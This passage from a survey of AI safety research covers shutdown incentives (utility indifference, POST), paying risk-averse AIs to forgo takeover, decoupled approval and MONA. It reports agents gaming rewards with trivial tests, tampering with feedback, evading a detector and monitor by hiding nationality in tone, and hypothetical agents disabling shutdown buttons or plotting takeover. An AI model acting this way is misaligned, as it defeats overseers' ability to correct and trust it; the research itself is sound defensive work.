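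Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Roughly, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat two possible futures alike if they are mirror images that the prior treats alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property.

In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects the direction. In simplified form, any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 for a step to the right becomes the true probability. Many different forecasts would therefore be accurate, and a predictor could choose among them to steer the point. To steer it towards position 5, the predictor would forecast 0.75 at every position below 5, including 2 and −2. Consequence-invariance rules this out because it requires the forecasts at 2 and −2 to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.5. Steering towards 0 is allowed, because it means forecasting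 0.25 at 2 and 0.75 at −2. So the condition rules out some goals but not a goal that is its own mirror image. How much it rules out in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Their main theorem limits the probability of this to

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a billion. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, argues that predictors with goals take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The reason is that serious harm would need many coordinated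 errors.

Coordinated errors may be more likely than this suggests. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to understate the danger on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of error on each. The chance of all 100 errors is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if they are independent, but 10% if they all come from one mistaken concept. Neural networks use the same internal features for many questions, so the second case deserves at least as much attention as the first. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental correlations of this kind in C, but their reasons for expecting C to be small are informal.

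The theorem also measures safety relative to the posterior, so it assumes that an exact posterior would be safe to use. Christiano's argument about hostile hypotheses challenges that assumption, because the prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest also favors short descriptions. They reply that models that could support a complicated harmful plan should be rare under a broad prior. But in Christiano's argument, a short program can contain the planners without describing their plan.

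A predictor with no incentive to influence outcomes also has no incentive to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the probability of a specified harm, and blocks the answer or action if the increase exceeds a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the predictor's forecasts with independent checks. Unlike the predictor, the guardrail requires people to decide what counts as harm and how much added risk is too much.

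The limit is hard to choose because the guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. A limit of 1 would block an action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, a log-odds increase of 1.1, but allow one that raises it from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.4.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that interact. They also have no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, and they concede that outside tests can hardly confirm consequence-invariance. The announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes the work as a mathematical framework, not a working system (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

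Companies mostly want agents. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he had found a way to turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics mentioned in the interview doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. The theorem in the safety paper covers only the predictor, so the safety of agents built on it is a separate problem.

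## Preferences under which risky action does not pay

A dangerous action can advance an agent's goal and still lose the agent more than it gains. Designers can try to ensure this by shaping the agent's preferences so that it cares little about the gains or has too much to lose by trying. Shutdown is the simplest test case, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay switched on.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

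Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. To remove its reason to do so, Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent by adding a fixed amount to the value of the outcome it disliked. A later article with the same title calls this the first technical proposal for the shutdown problem, but not a successful one. The amount was the same for every action, so if an action served the AI's normal goal but ruined the goal it would switch to, the AI still had a reason to prevent the switch.

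In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made the amount depend on the action. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

Suppose normal work is worth 8 to the agent, shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers have a 40% chance of pressing the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2. If it gives up half a point to disable the button, it gets 7.5, so it disables the button. If shutting down were worth 12 instead, the agent would prefer that the programmers press the button, and might do harm to make them press it.

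Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S. For an action a, it is

f(a) = E[ U_N | not pressed; a ] − E[ U_S | pressed; a ].

In the example, f is 7, so the agent expects 8 whether or not anyone presses the button. Disabling the button would lower this to 7.5. If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down because it can no longer change the correction.

With the correction, the expected utility of every action equals E[ U_N | not pressed; a ]. Before the button is pressed, the agent therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it. This causes two failures.

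Suppose an agent that builds heavy machinery is writing the software for it. Adding code that stops the machines when the agent is shut down would lower its score for normal work by 0.01 points. Without that code, the machines would keep running, so shutdown would score −1,000.

| Software | Normal work | Shutdown | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stopping code | 7.99 | 1 | 6.99 | 7.99 |
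| Without stopping code | 8 | −1,000 | 1,008 | 8 |

The correction offsets the whole loss, so the agent leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so no matter how small the saving or how bad the resulting shutdown.

The other failure is that the agent can gain by arranging when the button gets pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. Such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they failed.

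Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the second problem. The agent would estimate what would have happened without the button press, instead of what is likely given that there was no press. Holtman's altered world-models and path-specific objectives work this way. Soares and colleagues considered the first problem harder, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to its button being pressed also removes its interest in shutting down properly.

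The correction must also match the agent's own expectations. If the designers set it to 6 in the example, the agent would expect 7 after a press and 8 otherwise, and would give up as much as 0.4 points to disable the button. The correction also has to be recalculated as the agent learns, because one that was right at the start would become wrong if the agent then won a lottery.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

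Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposed designing agents that have no preferences about when they shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), under which the agent has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between a 5-step history with 4 coins and a 10-step history with 9 coins would choose the longer one if it had one more coin. A POST agent would still have no preference between them, so making a longer history more rewarding doesn't make the agent prefer it.

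Most actions lead to gambles over histories, so the agent also needs a rule for comparing gambles. Thornley proposes that it compare actions separately at each history length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the agent collects coins and must give up one coin to block its shutdown button.

| Action | Chance of 5 steps | Coins in 5 steps | Chance of 10 steps | Coins in 10 steps | Expected coins |
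|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6 |
| Block the button | 5% | 3 | 95% | 8 | 7.75 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because it expects 7.75 coins from blocking and 6 from leaving it alone. The POST agent compares the options separately at each length, and leaving the button alone gives it 4 coins instead of 3 at one length and 9 instead of 8 at the other. The only benefit of blocking is a better chance of a long history. The agent puts no weight on that, so it won't give up even one coin for it.

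With these preferences, the agent can be badly wrong about how likely the programmers are to press the shutdown button, or how well blocking it would work, and still have no reason to resist. But it must expect to lose something by resisting. If it expected to lose nothing by blocking the button, it would have no preference either way and might block it. If it expected melting the button down to earn it an extra coin however long it ran before shutdown, it would melt the button.

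Helpers are a problem here too, because an agent that cares about coins collected after its own shutdown could build a second agent to keep collecting them. Building the helper would raise the value of a history of any given length, so POST alone wouldn't discourage it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents of this kind. The agents moved around small simulated grids collecting coins, and could make the game longer by moving onto a button. Cullen and colleagues scored them on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of the same length.

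The training used a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. As a simplified example, suppose an agent perfectly plays two games, each of which can be short or long. The first earns a reward of 1. The second earns 1 if its length is different and 0.5 if its length is the same. An agent that always picks the long game gets 1.5 in total. One that picks at random gets 1.75 on average, which is the best it can do if it can't remember the first game. Collecting fewer coins would lower the reward at either length, so the agent also learns to play well.

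The agents were meant to choose their game's length at random, so a fully neutral agent in a two-length game delays its own shutdown half the time. Random choice suggests that the agent doesn't care about length, but the safety argument also requires that it won't give up anything to change the length, even in situations quite unlike its training. A grid with coins and a button is a reasonable place to begin testing that, but it contains no operators to deceive and no way to build a helper.

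### Making takeover a bad bet

Both of those proposals are about shutdown. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, addresses takeover more generally. It assumes that training has failed and the AI has some goal of its own, such as making paperclips. If developers would shut down any AI that openly pursued such a goal, the AI has little to lose by rebelling. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money, subject to checks.

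The trouble is the price. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and it values resources in proportion to their amount. To buy its cooperation, developers would have to offer more than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. The suggested utility function for an AI with wealth w is

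u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how risk-averse it is. The running example uses α = 0.01 per dollar.

If this AI can choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, it takes the $40, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The certain $40 has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 0.33, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.32. The AI would take the gamble over any certain sum below about $38.

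The function never rises above 1, however large w becomes. A 50% chance of the whole universe therefore has a utility of at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks that if it cooperates, it has only a 51% chance of receiving the promised payment x, and that either a broken promise or a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds when x is more than about $393. If p is the AI's estimate of its chance of being paid and q its estimate of its chance of taking over, the general condition is

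x > (1/α) × ln( p / (p − q) ).

| Chance of payment (p) | Chance of takeover (q) | Smallest sufficient payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 95% | 90% | $294 |
| 90% | 90% | None is enough |

No payment, however large, will deter the agent unless it believes that it is more likely to be paid than to succeed at a takeover. If it believes this, a small payment is enough, except when the two probabilities are very close. An overconfident AI may lack this belief even when its real chance of taking over is tiny.

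At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Each running copy might need its own wage if copies don't care about one another's money. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would need about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a very capable AI's work could justify.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the AI may prefer a small, nearly certain gain from stealing to a larger, less certain payment for cooperating. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, the expected utility is 0.09 for stealing and 0.50 for cooperating, so the AI cooperates. With α = 0.1, it is 0.63 for stealing and 0.51 for cooperating, so the AI steals.

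The same arithmetic could help developers get honest effort from a misaligned AI. Suppose they want it to settle a research question whose answer would reduce its chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. They would have to offer almost 2% of the universe to an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, but only $1.99 to the risk-averse one. Research that nobody can evaluate yet is harder to buy, and one suggestion is to pay for it later. If the AI had to give up its whole 50% chance of takeover and wait five years for payment, and still thought the promise 51% likely to be kept, the price would be about $633.

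### Trust, growing strength and delayed attempts

An AI has good reasons to doubt such promises, since developers control nearly everything it sees and users will probably make it fake offers. Forethought suggests building a public record of actual payments, reserving certain channels for genuine offers, and setting up legal bodies such as charitable trusts to make the payments. Small sums help because the AI can see that developers can easily afford them. Trust in the developers would also protect against rival offers from outsiders. If the AI gives the developers' offer of $394 a 51% chance of being honoured and a stranger's offer no more than 50%, the stranger can't win it over even by offering it the whole universe.

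An AI could still take its wages and rebel later, when it may be stronger and more likely to succeed. If it is 95% sure of being paid, the price of its cooperation is about $75 when its chance of takeover is 50%, and $294 when that chance is 90%. At 95%, no payment would be enough. Wealth alone would not make the AI bolder, because an agent with this utility function accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. No other kind of risk aversion has this property. The AI would also be very reluctant to put its savings into risky investments.

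Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. It replies that weaker AIs will come first, and that they may be unsure whether an apparent opportunity is a test. Developers could pay those AIs to reveal their real goals and to help make their successors safe. These deals can provide only time and information, and they expire unless someone uses that time and information to solve the original problem.

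An AI might also reason its way out of such a preference, since most people would think it foolish to choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of everything. But the preference is consistent. The AI still maximises an expected utility, so the usual sequences of trades that drain money from inconsistent agents wouldn't work on it. Repeating the gambles doesn't undermine the preference either, because an AI that would refuse each of a set of independent gambles would also refuse the whole set. This removes some reasons for a reflective agent to change its mind, though a trained network may not follow this utility function closely enough for these arguments to apply.

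### When nobody knows what the agent values

Developers wouldn't need to know an AI's final goal to pay it, because money and computing time are useful for almost any goal. But a payment has no value to the AI if the checks on its spending forbid what it cares about.

Developers could train an AI to be risk-averse about made-up points instead of money, which would cost nothing. However, the AI might also want paperclips without limit, and then it would still have a reason to take over. Forethought conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about real resources, such as money, is more likely to change its underlying goals. A rational AI that valued each paperclip equally, and correctly believed that every dollar buys one, would not be risk-averse about dollars. Making it risk-averse about them would require changing its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and changing its beliefs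 or rationality would hurt its performance elsewhere.

This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the AI has the preference. An AI that already has an ambitious goal and understands that it is in training could make cautious choices just to protect that goal. Forethought says that developers would then be "in trouble", and hopes that AIs learn risk aversion quickly enough to have it before they reach that point.

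With some goals, taking over might look to a risk-averse AI like the best way to prevent very bad outcomes. Suppose the AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. Rebelling lowers that chance to 10%, because a successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one partly offset by 394 blue paperclips, which the AI buys with its pay. With α = 0.01, the partly offset catastrophe is only about 2% as bad. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe, which is slightly better than the 10% chance from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

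The margin is small because the AI barely trusts the offer to begin with. The calculation also assumes that the AI could still receive and spend its pay during a catastrophe, which might not be possible if the catastrophe destroyed the economy. Forethought warns against giving a risk-averse AI the sole goal of maximising human welfare, because such an AI might try to make humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of some worse fate.

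### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can offer an AI $100 in training but not a real chance to take over the world, so they have to hope that caution learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. Every trained preference has a similar problem.

One way to train the preference is to offer the AI gambles for real money and reward the choices that match the desired utility function. Another is to adjust its pay during ordinary training, so that its expected utility rises and falls exactly with its expected reward. For a single task with a reward r between 0 and 1, and an AI that starts with nothing, one version of Forethought's rule is a payment of

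100 × ln( 1 / (1 − 0.5r) ) dollars.

A reward of 0.5 earns the AI $28.77 and a reward of 1 earns $69.31. Suppose one method always gets 0.5 and another gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training favours neither, because they have the same average reward. But the uncertain method pays $34.66 on average, almost $6 more than the certain one. An AI that learns to treat the two as equal is therefore giving up a higher average payment for certainty, as the utility function requires. This way of training works only if a task has more than two possible rewards, since with only two, caution doesn't change which method is better.

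Early experiments have used imaginary money. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make cautious choices at low stakes, then tested it at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal activity.

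That is a large change from so little training, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is far too unreliable as a safeguard. An AI that cooperated 70% of the time and faced ten independent chances to rebel would cooperate in all ten only about 3% of the time.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the preference to models instead of demonstrating it. They wrote short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as if those statements were always in their prompt. They then changed the format of the choices, for example by hiding a choice inside a longer task or requiring the model to use a software tool. In these tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples or paired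 answers. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious to accept gambles that were only slightly favourable.

Statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than instructions for particular situations. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate reward, which could make a promise to pay for research in five years less attractive to them.

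Frontier models that haven't been trained to be risk-averse are far from cautious enough. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes, and about 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol would give up nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. By comparison, an agent with α = 0.01 would prefer $70 for certain to a coin toss for $20 million. The models' caution increases with the stakes, which is the useful direction, but this also means that a test at one scale can't establish how a model will behave at another.

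### Agents that aim for enough

A risk-averse agent still maximises, so its safety depends on which option scores slightly higher. An aspiration-based agent instead has a target for its expected total and accepts any policy that meets it. It doesn't prefer policies that would exceed the target.

In the earlier open-office example, the assistant expects 8 points from answering ten questions honestly, or 9.4 from its plan to control its scores. An assistant that maximises its expected score chooses the plan, but one that aims for an expected score of exactly 8 answers honestly, because the plan would overshoot its target.

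But dangerous policies can also meet the target. A takeover with an 80% chance of earning 10 points and a 20% chance of earning none also has an expected total of 8. The designers therefore need a second rule for choosing among acceptable policies, such as favouring those that disturb their surroundings least. An agent that follows that rule as hard as it can is a maximiser again, and may seek control to prevent disturbances.

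The incentive for risky action also depends on how the target is defined. Suppose the assistant scores zero on its first two questions. If it insists on 8 points in total, it now needs a perfect score on the other eight questions, and tampering may be the only way to achieve that. It can carry on working honestly if its target was an expected total of 8 points, calculated at the start, because that target already allowed for bad luck. An agent that maximises its probability of reaching 8 points would be even worse than one that insists on 8, since more power would nearly always raise that probability a little.

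Aspiration-based agents need to believe that some harmless policy meets the target, but they don't need to trust anyone's promises or believe that a takeover would probably fail. If honest work on a harder task earned only 3 points, the assistant could reach a target of 8 only by taking dangerous options. The designers would therefore have to know roughly what honest work can achieve before setting the target, and they often won't know this for the most valuable tasks.

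## Feedback that does not reward long plans

A designer can give an agent an altered world-model or a modest target only if they control how it plans. Developers who train a neural network often have no separate planner to edit, but they control the feedback. They choose which actions to score and whether a later score counts in favor of an earlier action. Two designs from researchers at Google DeepMind change only these choices, so neither needs an explicit world-model.

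### Judging an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked how an agent could learn a task if it could tamper with every channel that carries its feedback. In their setup, a supervisor gives each action an approval score for how good it is overall, including its later effects. Because the score covers those effects, the agent only has to learn to take the action with the highest expected approval.

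Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose an assistant can either work honestly, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. It receives 1 after honest work and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the score affects only the action it asked about. If tampering 30% of the time inflates scores by 3 on average, that average is the same whichever action the agent asks about.

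| Training method | Average score for honest work | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval, with the agent tampering 30% of the time | 4 | 3 |

Honest work scores 1 more than tampering, however often the agent tampers. The agent can still tamper, but training no longer favors tampering. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses a similar separation, since it earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads.

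The separation can fail if the agent's policy drifts during training. Suppose the agent chooses tampering 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. In the first half it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so most of its questions about tampering coincide with inflated scores. Over the whole of training, the scores for those questions average 8.2, compared with 2.8 for questions about honest work. A learner that keeps a running average for each action can come to prefer tampering. Uesato and colleagues found this in Q-learning and corrected it by giving more weight to questions the agent rarely asks. In the two-action example, the corrected version favored honest work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval in none.

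The proofs also assume that tampering inflates every score equally. This assumption fits an agent that presses a button to add points, but not one that persuades its supervisor that tampering is good. If tampering adds 10 only to scores for tampering, the average score for tampering is 10 times the probability that the agent tampers. Training then favors tampering once that probability exceeds 0.1. This calculation suggests that decoupling still helps while such actions are rare, as Uesato and colleagues suspected, but they left the question open.

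### Tampering with blocks in a simulated room

Uesato and colleagues tested these methods in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a door is worth 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
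|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, using Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, using Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, using policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, using policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent whose feedback bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

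(A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.) The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident, so its 6% is a reasonable baseline, which the best decoupled agent matched.

The detector failed because the agent learned to get around it by moving each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, the agent tampered without setting off the detector.

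Training on approval produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. The agent still tampered when it came across the blocks while collecting apples, but it did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering.

These results are good, and the method has matching theory, but the supervisor was unusually well informed. It was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it answered questions over about 100 million steps. A person would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees, and could answer only a tiny fraction of those questions. Each result is also an average of only two training runs.

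### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) keeps the short horizon of approval but drops the decoupling. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, even when nobody can recognise the hack. In this kind of hacking, an agent gets a high reward for unwanted behavior through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

A common form of reinforcement learning runs the agent, records its actions, and then adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

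θ ← θ + α × Σ Gᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely, so an action with a larger credit Gᵢ gets a stronger push. The two methods differ in how they calculate the credit:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: Gᵢ = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
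- MONA: Gᵢ = rᵢ + Aᵢ

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In ordinary training, an action gets credit for whatever happens later, whether or not anyone understands why, while in MONA it gets credit for later effects only through the overseer's forecast. BoMAI, by comparison, counts every reward in its current episode.

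Developers can cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the forecasts to the rewards, and use their usual training algorithm. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has that incentive on the forecast, so it can gain by making an action look good to the overseer.

### A two-step exploit

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the agent's reward for the program is the share of those tests it passes. The agent can cheat by writing tests so trivial that almost any program passes them. The figures below are made up, but as in *MONA*, the overseer's score for the tests has a weight of only 0.1. That score is used as both a reward and a forecast.

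| Tests | Overseer's score | Weighted score | Later reward for the program | Credit under ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA favors the thorough ones as long as the overseer scores the trivial tests slightly lower, even if the overseer doesn't understand the trick. Under ordinary training, the overseer would have to score the trivial tests more than 2 points lower to cancel the later gain, but the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

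But if the overseer scored both sets of tests equally, MONA would not favour either. Daniel Filan raised this problem when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, on the AXRP podcast in 2025. In the experiment, a language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, as a person would. He added that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The experiment's success may therefore depend on a mild preference for comprehensive tests that nobody deliberately built in.

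### Three experiments and an inconclusive one

The researchers ran the test-writing task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. Both training methods used the same rewards. The model was already good at simple programming, so they prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method.

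After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Without the bad-programmer prompt, ordinary training still produced the cheat, but the model learned nothing new from MONA. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA avoids the cheat than that it improves a capable model.

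In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A decision scored 1 point if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

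The MONA agent roughly reached that limit, and the ordinary agent exceeded it. The ordinary agent's summaries did not mention nationality, but they described English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The results were similar in all five runs of each method.

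This is strong evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

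The third experiment allowed longer plans. On a 4 × 4 grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's published data for neural networks.

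| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that initially cheated every time, so it does more than steer a new agent away from discovering the trick. However, the researchers calculated the forecasts from a policy that already did the task perfectly, so the result shows what MONA can do when the overseer knows a good plan.

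The team learned little from a fourth experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and they could have earned more by agreeing to take turns winning at low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce such an agreement and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary agents tried several ways of cooperating, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

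### Where the forecast comes from

MONA only protects against cheating if the forecast does not depend on later outcomes that the agent can manipulate. An experiment with the loan task broke this rule by giving each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model, letting that copy make the decision, and using the resulting score as the forecast. The agent started cheating again by learning to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. It was still optimising only one step, but the reward for that step now included the consequences of the manipulation.

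A forecast can be more or less tied to outcomes, and *MONA* ranks the options roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer forms the forecast | What the agent can still gain from |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after this action | Actions that would help the overseer |
| Estimates how useful the action will be to the agent | Actions whose usefulness the overseer can see |
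| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | Anything the predictor foresees, including a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

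The test-writing and loan experiments used the second option. The prediction market is dangerous even though its traders have no outcome to observe yet. A trader who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why. A better forecaster therefore helps only if it forecasts what the overseer wants instead of what the reward will be.

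Real overseers will usually need a trained model to make most of the forecasts, since people can't judge millions of steps. Heath tried this on the camera task, using simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to cheating. The best run never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

As Heath also points out, that is hardly evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. The run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back. Heath confirmed the original contrast between MONA and ordinary training using the published data but did not repeat the full neural network training, so this is not an independent replication of the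 main result.

### When one step is enough

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In some runs of the programming task, the agent wrote a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Lindner told AXRP that single-step hacks should be easier to detect and fix than multi-step ones, because the agent has fewer ways to deceive people and less chance to reach situations they don't understand.

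This makes the size of a step a safety decision. A step could be one message, one web request, or an hour of work that the overseer scores only at the end. *MONA* recommends the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, the safe size might be too small to be practical, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

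One of the paper's examples shows how much the boundary between steps matters. An agent that is supposed to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. According to the paper, MONA wouldn't, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer. This argument is convincing if compressing and sending are separate steps. But if the agent can do both in one step, and the scanner's penalty is part of that step's reward, then compressing the code increases the agent's immediate reward.

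The overseer's forecast can also be wrong in a way that rewards a long plan. Filan raised an argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had criticised short-horizon training in 2020. In the argument, an AI is writing a book, and a person scores the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The person might predict that the book will sell well but not realise that it will be propaganda for AI. The score would then reward the first step of a harmful plan, even though the training signal included no later outcomes.

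Lindner answered similar worries by arguing that a hack would have to look at least as good as an honest plan, and that the strategies a system tries by default will probably look worse to people. This seems likely for strategies that an agent stumbles on. The argument is less reassuring for an agent that is very good at getting approval, since MONA rewards that skill.

MONA also does not guarantee that the agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The first step might earn a high score for an innocent reason and leave the agent in a position to finish the hack. A trained agent may also act with a longer horizon than it was trained on. The researchers claim only that MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack, and they consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that results from optimisation during training.

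### What the short horizon costs

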